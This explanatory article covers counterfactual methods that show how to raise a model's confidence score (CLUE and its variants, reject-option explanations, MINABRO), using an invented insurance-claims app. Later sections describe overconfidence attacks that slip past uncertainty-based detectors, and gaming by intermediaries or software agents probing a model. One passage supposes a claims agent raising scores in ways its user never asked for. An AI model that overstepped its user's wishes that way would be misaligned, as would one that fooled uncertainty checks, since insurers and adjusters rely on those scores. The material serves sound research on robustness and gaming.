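# Advice on raising a model's confidence, and how it can be gamed

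## What does it mean to tell someone how to raise a model's confidence?

Many machine-learning models give each prediction a confidence score, which is the estimated probability that the prediction is right. Organisations use this score to decide which cases to leave to the machine and which to give to a person. In the early 2020s, researchers in explainable AI, who try to make the outputs of such models intelligible to people, began to build methods that show users which changes to an input would make the model more certain. This confidence advice can prompt someone to supply a missing fact, but it can also show them how to get a high score that the case doesn't justify.

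Take an insurer whose model pays a car-damage claim automatically when it is at least 90% confident that the claim is valid, and otherwise sends the claim to a human adjuster. A driver reports that another car hit hers in a car park. She uploads a photograph and a short description, and the claim scores 70%. The insurer's app then lists what would raise the figure: a sharper photograph, a repair invoice, a fuller account of the collision. The case is invented, but its parts exist. IMD's *Lemonade*, a business-school case study of the American insurer of that name, describes claims paid in three seconds. Celent, a research firm, describes a product with which insurers set their own confidence thresholds for repair estimates made from photographs, and can approve automatically the estimates that pass. (Those thresholds concern the cost of the repair. The invented insurer's threshold concerns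 whether the claim is valid at all.)

### Scores, calibration and thresholds

A confidence score is the probability a model gives, in numbers or words, that its answer is correct. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways to compute one. The simpler uses the probability that the model assigns to its favoured answer. The other uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers. With two answers, entropy is 1 bit for an even split, 0.88 bits for 70–30 and 0.47 bits for 90–10. For a yes-or-no question, both methods rank cases in the same order, and both ignore which answer the model favours. If the model gives a driver's claim a 5% chance of being valid, it is 95% confident in an answer the driver doesn't want. Useful advice to the driver therefore has to raise the score without changing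 the answer, and Le and colleagues include this condition in their method.

Nothing described so far ensures that a model's stated confidence is accurate. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the claims it scores at 90% are valid. This is a fairly weak property. If 70% of all claims are valid, a model that gives every claim 70% is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting them. Calibration also describes a batch of claims, so a single confident mistake doesn't refute it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show an image classifier that wrongly labelled one picture "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and another "stone wall" with 88%, and even a calibrated model would make some errors like these. Often, though, the number shouldn't be called a probability at all. Artelt, Brinkrolf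 and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, warn that some models output a score between 0 and 1 with no statistical foundation. Developers who want a model to report its confidence truthfully can grade it with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest expected reward when it reports its true probability.

The usual justification for the 90% threshold is cost. Suppose that paying an invalid claim loses the insurer $1,000, that a human review costs $100, and that the adjuster always gets the answer right. If a claim has probability *p* of being valid, paying it automatically carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is less than the cost of a review exactly when *p* exceeds 0.9. Below that threshold the model abstains, meaning that it declines to decide or passes the case to a human. Computer scientists call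 this mechanism a reject option. Artelt and colleagues write it as a certainty function *r*(*x*) and a threshold *θ*, where the model rejects an input *x* whenever *r*(*x*) < *θ*. In the insurance example, rejecting an input means sending the claim to a human, not denying it.

### Noise and ignorance

Artelt and colleagues give two reasons why a model might abstain. The case may lie close to the boundary between the classes, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. These roughly match an old distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the distinction with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" as she is about the coin, but a dictionary can resolve only her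 uncertainty about the word. In the insurer's case, genuine and staged bumps may look alike in photographs, however many past claims the model has trained on. Or the driver may own a rare car that hardly appears in the training data.

A score of 70% is compatible with either. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the coin again to show why. If nothing is known about a coin, averaging over every possible bias gives a probability of one half for heads, the same as for a coin known to be fair.

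The driver can't fix the shortage of rare cars in the training data, which is the insurer's job, but she can often reduce the supposedly irreducible kind of uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, points out that measuring additional features can lower aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the simplest case, in which two classes overlap on one measurement but can be separated once the model has a second. A model that can't distinguish genuine bumps from staged ones using a photograph alone may be able to if it also has footage from the car park's camera. But a model with more inputs needs more data to fit, so epistemic uncertainty goes up. What counts as noise therefore depends on the model's inputs, and *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty "a modeling decision about where to stop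 refining".

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty have proved harder to measure separately than to define. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in agents built on language models, cites experiments in which measures of aleatoric uncertainty identified unfamiliar inputs about as well as measures of epistemic uncertainty did, although unfamiliarity is supposed to be epistemic. *Position* (2026), a different paper, cites results in which the aleatoric measures did better. An app would therefore have weak grounds for telling the driver that the trouble is the photograph rather than the model.

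### Explanation and recourse

Confidence advice builds on two older ideas, counterfactual explanations and recourse. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to an input that would change the model's output. In the stock example, which Le and colleagues repeat, a bank turns down an applicant who earns $30,000 but would have lent to her if she earned $45,000. Recourse is advice to a person on what to change to get a better decision. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) distinguish between identifying the profile that would have got the loan, which is explanation, and identifying the actions that would have led to that profile, which is recommendation. Finding the profile requires only the model, but recommending actions requires knowing how things in the world cause one another, because a person who changes one feature usually changes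 others with it. For example, "With an invoice, your claim would have scored 92%" is an explanation, while "ask the garage to itemise the repair" is a recommendation.

Artelt and colleagues, who say they were the first to explain why a model abstains, offer the user "actionable feedback of what to change in order to be not rejected", which is almost exactly confidence advice. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) extends the idea to any kind of model but leaves open whether people find the explanations useful. Calculating confidence advice takes a small change to the method for calculating advice on how to change a model's decision. A hostile user can use the same calculation to produce an overconfidence attack, which slightly changes an input to lower the model's reported uncertainty, whether or not its answer is right. Most research on what happens when people follow such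 advice is about decisions, especially on loans, and applies to confidence only by analogy.

### Improvement, disclosure and gaming

Suppose the driver follows the advice and her score rises from 70% to 92%. She may have made an improvement, which changes the fact being predicted. For example, her claim may have been invalid because she listed an old scratch among the damage, and removing it from the claim made the claim valid. Or she may have made a disclosure, which gives the model better evidence of the fact without changing it, such as a new photograph of the bumper taken in daylight. She may also have gamed the model, which means raising the score without improving either the fact or the evidence for it. For example, she might find that descriptions containing the words "stationary" and "third party" score well, and add both to hers without giving any new information.

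Most of the literature has only two of these categories. It grew out of strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects alter their features, at a cost, to get the result they want. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, supply the formal version. A person with features *x* chooses the change *a* that maximises *f*(*x* + *a*) − *c*(*a*; *x*), the classifier's output minus the cost of the change. Let *Y* be the true state of affairs. The improvement that a classifier induces is then

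*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after people respond] − E[*Y* before].

If this is positive, the classifier encourages improvement; otherwise, by their definition, it encourages gaming. In the claim example, the daylight photograph counts as gaming because it doesn't change *Y*, which is whether the collision happened.

This hardly matters for a lender, because the applicant can still affect whether she will repay. Most of what makes an insurance claim valid, however, has already happened when the claimant first opens the app. A rule that allowed only advice leading to improvement would therefore forbid nearly everything worth telling her, but a rule that ignored the facts would permit gaming. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) takes the stricter line for decisions, using the example of a hospital that predicts from symptoms which visitors have Covid.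 Cough drops would get a visitor past the model but leave her just as infectious, so the method recommends only actions on the causes of infection, such as vaccination. But the hospital in the example also admits anyone with a recent test certificate, so the best advice at the door is surely to take a test, which discloses whether a visitor is infected without changing it.

New evidence can properly raise confidence in a claim even though the underlying fact hasn't changed, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase. A calibrated 70% means odds of 7 to 3 that the claim is valid, and 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so moving from one to the other requires evidence about 3.9 times as likely to accompany a valid claim as an invalid one. A clear picture of the other car's paint on the bumper might meet that standard. The words "third party" might also have met it in the insurer's old files, when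 nobody was choosing words to influence the model. Once the app has recommended those words to everyone, they appear equally often in valid and invalid claims, so the ratio drops to 1 and the proper figure is 70% again, whatever the model outputs. On the costs assumed above, the insurer then loses an expected $300 on each such claim it pays automatically, three times the cost of a review.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in lending. Applicants open dummy credit-card accounts to raise their scores, the model loses accuracy, the lender retrains it, and the old advice stops working. This is a performative effect, a change in the data caused by people responding to the model or to its advice.

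Another sign of honest disclosure is that it can lower the score of the person who makes it. A calibrated model's average score after seeing new evidence must equal its score before. If a sharper photograph would raise 60% of claims like the driver's from 70% to 95%, it must lower the other 40% to 32.5%. So advice that raises everyone's score can't be working by drawing out new information.

Claimants choose what to show. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) starts from American college applicants, who usually take whichever of two admission tests suits them better. *The Value of Context* (2024) models a person who may reveal only true facts but chooses which ones to reveal, and a human evaluator who takes that choice into account. A driver who takes eight photographs and uploads the most favourable one has not lied, but a model that treats it as a typical photograph will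 still overrate her claim. Whether this is disclosure or gaming is a borderline question that depends on what the other seven photographs would have shown.

These labels don't settle who is in the right. Miller and colleagues concede that "gaming" and "improvement" usually carry a moral judgement made from the operator's point of view, and König and colleagues allow that gaming may be justified when a model does a morally questionable job. Forging an invoice and rewording a true description are both gaming, but only the forgery is fraud. Since seven in ten claims at the driver's score are valid, most people who get past the threshold by rewording are owed the money. König and colleagues also distinguish recourse from contesting a decision, which requires an explanation that is faithful to the model, including its flaws. If claims filed at night score lower, the driver has good grounds to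 complain, as well as a reason to file again at noon.

### Who would exploit the advice

A claimant with a valid claim gets paid faster, while one with an invalid claim gets a payout and avoids the adjuster, the person most likely to notice the problem. Neither files claims often enough to learn much about the model.

A paid intermediary handles many claims and can sell what it learns from them. Such a trade grew up around Colossus, which *"Colossus" Personal Injury Software* (Harleston, 1999), a report for the state of Connecticut, describes as a program that insurers license to help them evaluate bodily injury claims. Great Demands (2009), a firm that prepared demand letters for injury lawyers, advertised letters written for the requirements of Colossus and its rivals, in a format meant to ensure that the adjuster entered every "critical value driver". In a worked example, it put the average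 price at $400. The trade has continued, and BARBRI, a legal training company, scheduled a course for January 2026 with tips for dealing with adjusters who use "Colossus-type" software. The parallel with the insurer's model is loose, because Colossus helps to value injuries while the model judges whether claims are valid. Not all of this trade is gaming, since a paid letter can also show the adjuster a medical record that had been forgotten.

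A software agent, a program that carries out a task for a user over many steps, could submit a hundred wordings of the same description and keep the best. If the app returned a score each time, the agent would hardly need the advice. The money goes to whoever runs the agent, but an agent whose developer rewards it for claims paid has an incentive to raise the score in any way it can, including ways its user never asked for. Evidence from insurance is thin. Mingopoulos (2026), in *The AI Arms Race in Claims*, a sponsored article in a trade journal, reports that plaintiffs' law firms use AI to generate demands at volumes unthinkable two years earlier, but this is evidence about the number of demands, not about tuning them to raise a score.

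Some users would want to lower the model's confidence. At 92%, the insurer pays the driver at once, perhaps on an estimate made from photographs. If the bumper hides a bent frame, she would do better with an adjuster who can look underneath. *What is AI claims processing?*, a consumer guide, lists disputed claims, high-value losses and settlement appeals among the matters that human adjusters handle. She could mention the suspected damage, which is disclosure and may properly lower the model's confidence, or she could blur the photograph. Advice can be given for lowering confidence as easily as for raising it. Le and colleagues give the example of a model that is 70% confident an employee will leave the company, but would have been 40% confident if her daily rate had been 400 instead of 300. There is no documented case of claimants lowering their scores on purpose, so this is so far a guess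 based on their incentives.

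## How is advice on raising confidence computed?

To compute advice on raising confidence, a program starts from an input, such as the driver's claim at 70%, and searches for a similar input that the model would score with higher confidence. The difference between the two inputs is the advice. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how similar the inputs must be. If the program can change the input freely, it will often find a high score for an input that nobody would submit, but if it can change very little, it may find nothing.

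### CLUE

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, introduced a method called CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), which needs two models. The first makes the predictions, and in their work it is a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary neural network learns a single value for each of its internal weights. Theirs keeps at least 100 complete sets of weights, all of which fit the training data reasonably well, and averages their predictions. Where the sets disagree about an input, the average is spread over several answers and its entropy is high. (When the network predicts a quantity, such as a student's grade, CLUE uses the standard deviation instead.)

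The second model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn what typical inputs look like. An encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input. For pictures of handwritten digits, the code has 20 numbers and the picture 784 pixels. The decoder has learned from real digits, so most of what it produces resembles a digit. CLUE searches among the codes, not among the pixels:

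1. Encode the original input *x*₀ to get a starting code *z*.
2. Decode *z* into an input *x*.
3. Feed *x* to the prediction network and measure its uncertainty, *H*.
4. Add the distance between *x* and *x*₀ to get the loss, *L*(*z*) = *H*(*y* | *x*) + *d*(*x*, *x*₀).
5. Calculate how the loss changes with *z*, and move *z* a small step in the direction that reduces it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the loss stops falling, or 35 times at most, and decode the final *z*.

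The first term of the loss favours inputs about which the network is certain. The second keeps the search from wandering off to a clear-cut case that has nothing to do with the original. It has two parts of its own:

*d*(*x*, *x*₀) = *λₓ* ‖*x* − *x*₀‖₁ + *λ_y* *d_y*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*₀)).

The first part adds up the absolute changes to all the features, which tends to produce advice that changes only a few of them. The second part penalises changes to the prediction. The weights *λₓ* and *λ_y* set how much each part counts.

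This distance is statistical and has little to do with how hard a change would be for the person making it. In the experiments, switching a category (such as from "female" to "male") adds as much distance as moving a numerical feature by two standard deviations.

In their main experiments, Antorán and colleagues set *λ_y* to zero, so CLUE could make the network more confident by changing its answer. An ambiguous 4 could become a clear 9, and the driver's doubtful claim could become one that the network confidently classifies as invalid. Raising *λ_y* makes such switches rarer, but a high value generally leaves more of the uncertainty in place. On the digits, with a moderate value, the predicted classes of the altered pictures matched the true labels more often than the original predictions did.

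### Why the search stays near realistic data

Without the autoencoder, the same search produces unrealistic inputs. Antorán and colleagues changed the pixels of an ambiguous digit directly, in the direction that lowered uncertainty fastest. The result was a speckled picture, with changes even to pixels that are blank in every real image, but the network classified it confidently. The picture is similar to an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to fool a model. The same problem occurs with tables of data, where a search that isn't limited to realistic values can advise a loan applicant to be −10 years old.

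The autoencoder can also fail if it is too simple. It may then remove whatever is unusual about an input when encoding it, which removes the uncertainty too. The resulting advice lists the features that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce, which may not be the ones that made the prediction network uncertain. For example, the advice might amount to telling a driver with a rare car to own a common one, even if the car didn't cause the uncertainty.

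Even a good autoencoder ensures only that the suggested input is plausible, not that it is true of the case in hand. For example, a decoder trained on insurance photographs could produce a realistic picture of a dent in a bumper that was never dented. Keeping the search near realistic data therefore rules out nonsensical inputs but not convincing false ones, which a forger would prefer anyway.

CLUE makes no assumptions about cause and effect, and its suggestions can be plausible but impossible to act on, which makes them useless as recourse. *Getting a CLUE* gives an example from COMPAS, a data set of American defendants from which the network predicts reoffending. The network was uncertain about a woman over 45 who was charged with a felony and had one previous conviction. CLUE found that the network would have been certain if she had been charged with a misdemeanour and had no previous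 conviction, or if she had been a man aged between 25 and 45 with the same record. The defendant can't act on either suggestion, but they may show a data scientist where the training data are thin. Antorán and colleagues chiefly had that use in mind, along with directing a doctor's attention to an odd test result.

### The user study

Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE against a synthetic ground truth and then on people. Each question in the main survey showed a participant two cases, one that left the network uncertain and one that didn't, and asked whether the network would be certain about a third. The survey had four versions, which differed only in the source of the "certain" case: CLUE, another person's selection, a random draw, or local sensitivity analysis, a linear method that takes a single step in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest. Ten graduate students in machine learning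 took each version and answered 18 questions, half about law students and half about the COMPAS defendants.

| Source of the "certain" case | Correct, all questions | Correct when the network was certain | Correct when it was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Another person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Random draw | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Linear method | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

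The last two columns show that the differences come almost entirely from the questions on which the network was certain. Everyone did well when the right answer was "uncertain", probably because an earlier participant had matched each test case with an uncertain case that resembled it. Judging from the averages, the network was certain on ten of the 18 questions, so a participant who answered "certain" every time would have scored 55.6% and beaten the group with the linear method. CLUE gave people a better idea of what a high-confidence input looks like, which anyone who wants to raise a score needs to know, whatever their reasons.

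The gap between CLUE and the rest is large, and the reported p-values are tiny. But the test requires independent answers, and Antorán and colleagues concede that these may not have been independent. Each participant gave 18 of them. A smaller study with pictures also favoured CLUE. The researchers removed sevens with a dash through the stem and fours with a closed top from the training data, so that the network would be unsure of both. Five students who saw examples labelled "certain" or "uncertain" correctly judged 67% of new digits. Five others, who also saw how CLUE would alter the uncertain examples, correctly judged 88%.

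In both studies the participants were predicting a network's behaviour. None of them had an input of their own to change.

### Sets of CLUEs

There are usually many ways to make a model more certain, and a user may not be able to follow the one suggested. Running CLUE several times from slightly different starting points gives several suggestions, but doesn't control how far they are from the original input or how much they differ from one another. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) adds ways to control both.

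Their first variant, δ-CLUE, starts from random points but confines the search to codes within a distance δ of the original's code. A larger δ allows more certainty and less resemblance. Many of the answers turn out to be near-duplicates, so the second variant, ∇-CLUE, looks for *k* answers at once and rewards them for being different:

*L*(*z*₁, …, *z_k*) = average of the individual losses − *λ_D* *D*(*z*₁, …, *z_k*).

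*D* measures diversity. Ley and colleagues try several measures, and in the search they use the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance) for each pair of answers. For two answers a distance *d* apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are one unit apart, and close to 1 if they are very far apart. In tests with sets of ten, increasing *λ_D* made the answers more varied by almost every measure, with little loss of certainty. In the driver's case, ∇-CLUE would replace three suggestions about the photograph with a list of a photograph, an invoice and a fuller account of the collision, so she would still have two things to try if she had no invoice.

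The sets also show how often a model could become more certain of any of several different answers. In the experiments, changes within the permitted distance turned one blurry 2 into images that the model confidently classified as a 2, a 4 or a 9. This is useful for a developer to know, but showing a user only the 9 would be misleading.

The third variant, GLAM-CLUE, learns a single shift in the latent code instead of searching case by case. The shift moves uncertain members of a class, such as all the uncertain 4s, towards certain ones, and GLAM-CLUE then applies it to any new case. After about 18 seconds of training, it took 0.024 seconds per picture, about 200 times faster than CLUE's 4.7 seconds. The network still classified 98% of the uncertain 4s as 4s after the shift, compared with 87% for CLUE, which isn't tied to a class.

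Ley and colleagues intend GLAM-CLUE as a summary for people who audit a model, who would find one rule that covers a whole class useful. Such a rule would be worrying as advice to claimants, because it would raise the model's confidence in valid and invalid claims alike, as the words "third party" do once everyone uses them. Ley and colleagues didn't test any of the three variants on people, but say such experiments would be desirable.

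### Explaining an abstention

CLUE trades certainty against distance, and its answer may fall short of any particular threshold. An insurer that pays automatically at 90% has a more definite question, which is what the smallest change would be that gets a claim to 90. Artelt and colleagues pose it in just that form. For a rejected input *x*, find the *x*′ that

minimises ‖*x* − *x*′‖₁ subject to *r*(*x*′) ≥ *θ*,

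where *r* is the certainty function and *θ* the threshold. Their claim to have been first in explaining abstentions is open to doubt, since Antorán and colleagues had already run CLUE on the fifth or so of cases that were too uncertain to decide. But the formulation is cleaner, and for some models the search is fast and exact.

Those models are prototype-based classifiers, which store a few typical examples of each class and give an input the label of the nearest. One measure of certainty compares the (squared) distance to the nearest prototype, *d*₊, with the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class, *d*₋:

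*r* = (*d*₋ − *d*₊) / (*d*₋ + *d*₊).

Suppose the driver's claim is at distance 3 from a typical valid claim and 5 from a typical staged one. Then *r* is 2/8, or 0.25. If the threshold is 0.5, she needs a change that brings the distances to, say, 2 and 6. The algorithm finds the smallest sufficient change for each prototype and keeps the smallest of these. Since the condition concerns only certainty, the chosen change may be the one for a prototype of a staged claim.

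The usefulness of the answers depends heavily on the measure of certainty. On a data set of wines with 13 chemical features, the average explanation changed 2.8 features when certainty meant distance from the boundary between classes, and 5.7 with the measure above. When certainty meant the probability of the favoured class, which is the sense of "confidence score" that matters here, the average explanation changed 12.7 features, too many to be much use as advice.

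Artelt and colleagues also tested whether their explanations identify the real cause of an abstention. They added noise to 30% of the features, selected the cases that the model rejected only because of the noise, and measured what share of the noisy features the explanation named. With the formula above, the share was at least 96% on all four data sets. With distance from the boundary, it was between 45% and 72%. With probability, it was between 75% and 100%, but this overstates how well the method finds the cause, because an explanation that names nearly every feature will include most of the noisy ones anyway.

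The version for any kind of model, in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, has the opposite fault of leaving out too much. It samples inputs around the rejected one, checks which of them the model would reject, fits a small decision tree to the results, and reads the advice off the tree. The advice is short, usually about one feature, but it recovered on average only between 4% and 50% of the noisy features, depending on the model and the data. In the worst combination, the tree's result often differed from the model's even on whether the original input should be rejected. Following such short advice may therefore make the tree accept an input without fixing what was wrong with it.

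Anyone who can submit inputs and see which ones the model rejects can also use this version, even without access to the model's internals. This matters for gaming because an insurer that declines to publish advice can't stop an intermediary or a software agent from working out its own.

### What wouldn't help, and what holds the case back

Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Even if*, instead propose explaining an abstention by telling people which changes would *not* end it. In their loan example, the bank would still have turned the applicant down even if she had earned $500 more a month and hadn't had a second credit card. When a model abstains, their program looks for an input that is still below the threshold, is no less certain than the original, differs from it as much as possible, and differs in only a few features. It then repeats the search, discouraging features it has already used,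 to get a varied set. In tests with three explanations per case, the share that met the first two conditions ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the classifier and the data.

Artelt and Hammer say that telling people which changes won't help can save them wasted effort, or can persuade them that resistance is pointless, a use they call "evil". These statements can also mislead more subtly, because each is true only of its own change. Suppose a sharper photograph would take the driver from 70% to 82%, and an invoice would take her to 84%. "Even if you sent a sharper photograph, an adjuster would look at the claim" is true, and so is the same sentence about the invoice, yet the two together might well take her past 90%. Because the method prefers changes that don't lower certainty, some of the changes it lists as useless may work in combination.

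*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, March 2026) takes a third approach and identifies which features are enough, by themselves, to keep the model undecided. It covers linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The output is yes if the total is above an upper threshold and no if it is below a lower one, and the model abstains in between. The paper's method, MINABRO, finds the smallest set of features that, when fixed at their present values, keep the total between the thresholds whatever values the others take.

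A small invented case shows how. Let a claim's score be

4 × photograph + invoice + description − 3,

with each feature graded from 0 to 1, and let the model abstain between −2 and 2. The driver's photograph rates 0.7, which contributes 2.8. With the worst possible invoice and description her total is −0.2, and with the best it is 1.8. Both are inside the band, so the photograph alone is enough to explain the abstention. Neither of the other features would be, because a free choice of photograph can push the total out at either end. For a model with many features there are too many subsets to try one at a time, so MINABRO hands the problem to a standard solver, with one yes-or-no variable per feature and two constraints, one for the highest total that the free features allow and one for the lowest.

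The result guarantees that any change which ends the abstention must alter at least one feature in the set, so the driver learns that she has to change something about the photograph. This falls short of advice because she doesn't learn what to change, by how much, or whether the outcome would then be a yes. It is therefore less useful to honest and dishonest claimants alike.

On ten public data sets, MINABRO explained a rejected case in under a fifth of a second on average. An older method that also guarantees faithful explanations, but not the smallest ones, took about 65 seconds per case on the largest data set. MINABRO's explanations are often long, however. Two of 30 features were enough for a breast-cancer data set, but the explanation of every rejected case in a diabetes data set contained all eight features, which is uninformative, and explanations for pictures of 3s and 8s averaged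 533 of 784 pixels. One figure for heart-disease data looks wrong, because MINABRO's "smallest" sets averaged 6.84 features and the older method's averaged 6.61, which can't happen if both methods explained the same cases correctly.

### Explaining the score to lay people

The fullest evidence on how ordinary people take in such explanations comes from Le and colleagues. Their method looks for a changed input *x*′ that minimises

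‖*x* − *x*′‖ + |*U*(*x*′) − *T*|,

where *U* is the model's confidence and *T* a target that the user picks. *U*(*x*′) must land on the far side of *T*, and the predicted class must stay the same. The second term pulls the answer towards inputs that only just pass the target. The first counts a change as larger if it is to a feature that varies little from person to person.

*Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, defines confidence as *U* = |2*P* − 1|, the gap between the probabilities of the two possible answers. When the model gives its answer a probability of 85%, the participant sees 70%. Confidence ranks cases in the same order as the answer's probability, but someone who read the displayed figure as the chance of being right would considerably underrate the model.

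The researchers tried presenting the results as a table of examples and as a graph. In one example from the table, the model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a 63-year-old married service worker who works 12 hours a week earns less than $50,000. The table shows that this confidence would drop to 42.1% if he were in a skilled speciality and to 30.1% if he were a manager. The graph shows how confidence varies as one feature changes and the rest stay fixed.

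They ran the same experiment twice, once with a model that predicts income and once with a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Each time they recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They showed 30 people the tables, 30 the graphs, and 30, the control group, no explanation. Participants answered ten questions, each of which described three people and asked which one the model would be most confident about. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "I don't have enough information" scored zero. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the model on a ten-point scale.

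Both kinds of explanation improved understanding and trust in both experiments, with effect sizes above *r* = 0.41 (*p* below 0.005). Tables and graphs improved understanding about equally. Graphs led to more trust and satisfaction than tables in the income experiment, but the difference was not reliable in the other.

The control group was a weak comparison, however. Its members saw the three people and the predicted class but nothing about confidence, so they could only guess or decline to answer. The result shows that people can extract information from these explanations, but not that counterfactuals convey it better than a plain list of the model's scores for similar people would. The higher trust is even harder to interpret, because the experiments didn't examine whether that trust was warranted.

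Le and colleagues sorted 1,112 of the participants' written reasons, which are in some ways more instructive than the scores. In the employee experiment, some categories, such as job level, appeared as numbers, and people wrongly assumed that a higher number meant higher confidence. That assumption accounted for 39 of the 41 errors the researchers coded on such features among people with tables, and 21 of 27 among those with graphs. Others treated the examples as precedents instead of reading a trend from them. One person, offered daily rates of 200, 201 and 247, chose 247 because it was closest to the 400 in the example, although lower rates made the model more confident that an employee would leave. Several people would not extend a trend past the edge of the graph.

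Mistakes like these would matter more if the participants had been acting on the advice, because a claimant who reads a trend backwards will lower her own score. The experiments measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, not gaming. Participants earned money for predicting the model correctly, and none of them could raise a score or stood to gain from a higher one. Neither these experiments nor CLUE's were designed to measure how many people would use their new understanding to supply better evidence and how many would use it to make a weak case look stronger.

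### Language models

All these methods were built for tables of data or small pictures, and comparable ones for language models appear to be scarce. Fernandes and Rocha's review of earlier work lists half a dozen ways to explain abstention, none of them for a language model. Part of the reason must be technical. CLUE moves smoothly through a space of codes, whereas a prompt changes a word at a time. Swapping one word can alter the meaning more than swapping twenty, so "the smallest change" is hard to define. This problem can be overcome, since programs already generate counterfactual texts for other purposes, and Le and colleagues point out that their algorithms could be modified to search over confidence. The sampling approach would need even less adaptation. A program could reword a prompt many times, record the model's confidence each time, and report what the highest-confidence versions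 had in common.

None of these papers reports a product that shows users how to raise a confidence score, and the driver's app is hypothetical. The closest familiar example is probably a chatbot's clarifying question, such as "Was your car moving at the time?" Such a question invites the user to disclose a fact without revealing which answer would raise the score, whereas counterfactual advice also gives that answer.

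## When is the advice the same calculation as an attack?

Confidence advice and an overconfidence attack both start from an input on which a model has low confidence and search nearby for one on which its confidence is higher. The two searches can return the same input, and neither checks whether the higher confidence is justified.

### Two objectives

CLUE, the method that searches an autoencoder's codes, minimises uncertainty plus a penalty for distance, *H*(*x*′) + *d*(*x*′, *x*₀). Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, define the overconfidence attack as the search for a change *δ* that

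minimises *U*(*x* + *δ*) subject to ‖*δ*‖ < *ε*,

where *U* is the model's uncertainty and *ε* limits the size of the change.

The search for advice minimizes uncertainty plus a penalty for distance, while the attack minimizes uncertainty within a distance limit. The two can still give the same result. Suppose the search for advice settles on an input at distance *r* from the original. If any input at that distance or less had lower uncertainty, its total would be lower too, and the search would have returned it instead. The best advice is therefore also the best attack for an attacker who may move as far as *r*, provided that both measure distance in the same way and search the same inputs. δ-CLUE, the variant by Ley and colleagues, already looks for low uncertainty within a fixed radius, as the attack does, though it measures the radius between codes.

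Advice methods and attacks usually measure distance differently. CLUE's measure favours changes to a few features. Attacks on images usually limit the largest change to any one pixel, which spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture. An app also shows its advice to a person, who still has to find the invoice or take the photograph, whereas an attacker feeds the altered input straight to the model.

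### What the attacker wants

Researchers who study attacks on models first used uncertainty as a defence. Adversarial examples often leave a model unsure, so a system can flag inputs that have this effect. Ledda and colleagues describe one such detector, which caught 96% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pictures. A later attack that also lowered the model's uncertainty got past the detector 98% of the time, though it needed large changes to the pictures.

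Those attackers wanted wrong answers, but the attacker in the 2023 paper wants only to mislead whoever relies on the uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. Success is hard to define because nobody can look up the correct uncertainty of a single prediction, so Ledda and colleagues use a statistical definition. Uncertainty is useful when it tends to be high where the model is wrong, and the attack succeeds if it removes that correlation.

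An attacker can manipulate a model's uncertainty estimates in either direction. Lowering them makes people trust predictions that they should check. Raising them, which Ledda and colleagues call an underconfidence attack, makes every prediction look doubtful, so people either check everything or ignore the scores. Against the insurer, the first attack would get staged claims paid automatically, and the second would overwhelm the adjusters with legitimate claims.

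The 2023 experiments tested only the first. The most effective version on ordinary pictures, the "stabilizing attack", pushes the model towards the answer it already gives. This is very close to Le and colleagues' condition for good advice, that it should raise the score without changing the answer. The attacker also doesn't need to know the true answer.

On CIFAR-10, the attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, yet they reduced the variance among the predictions of five separately trained networks to about 10⁻⁶. The variance fell to about 10⁻⁴ for dropout, which needs less computation because it gets varied predictions from one network by switching off random parts of it. Accuracy didn't fall, so the models gave the same right and wrong answers as before, with much lower measured uncertainty for both. The group of five networks was the easiest to fool, which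 was surprising because averaging several networks is a widely respected way to measure uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger group might resist better.

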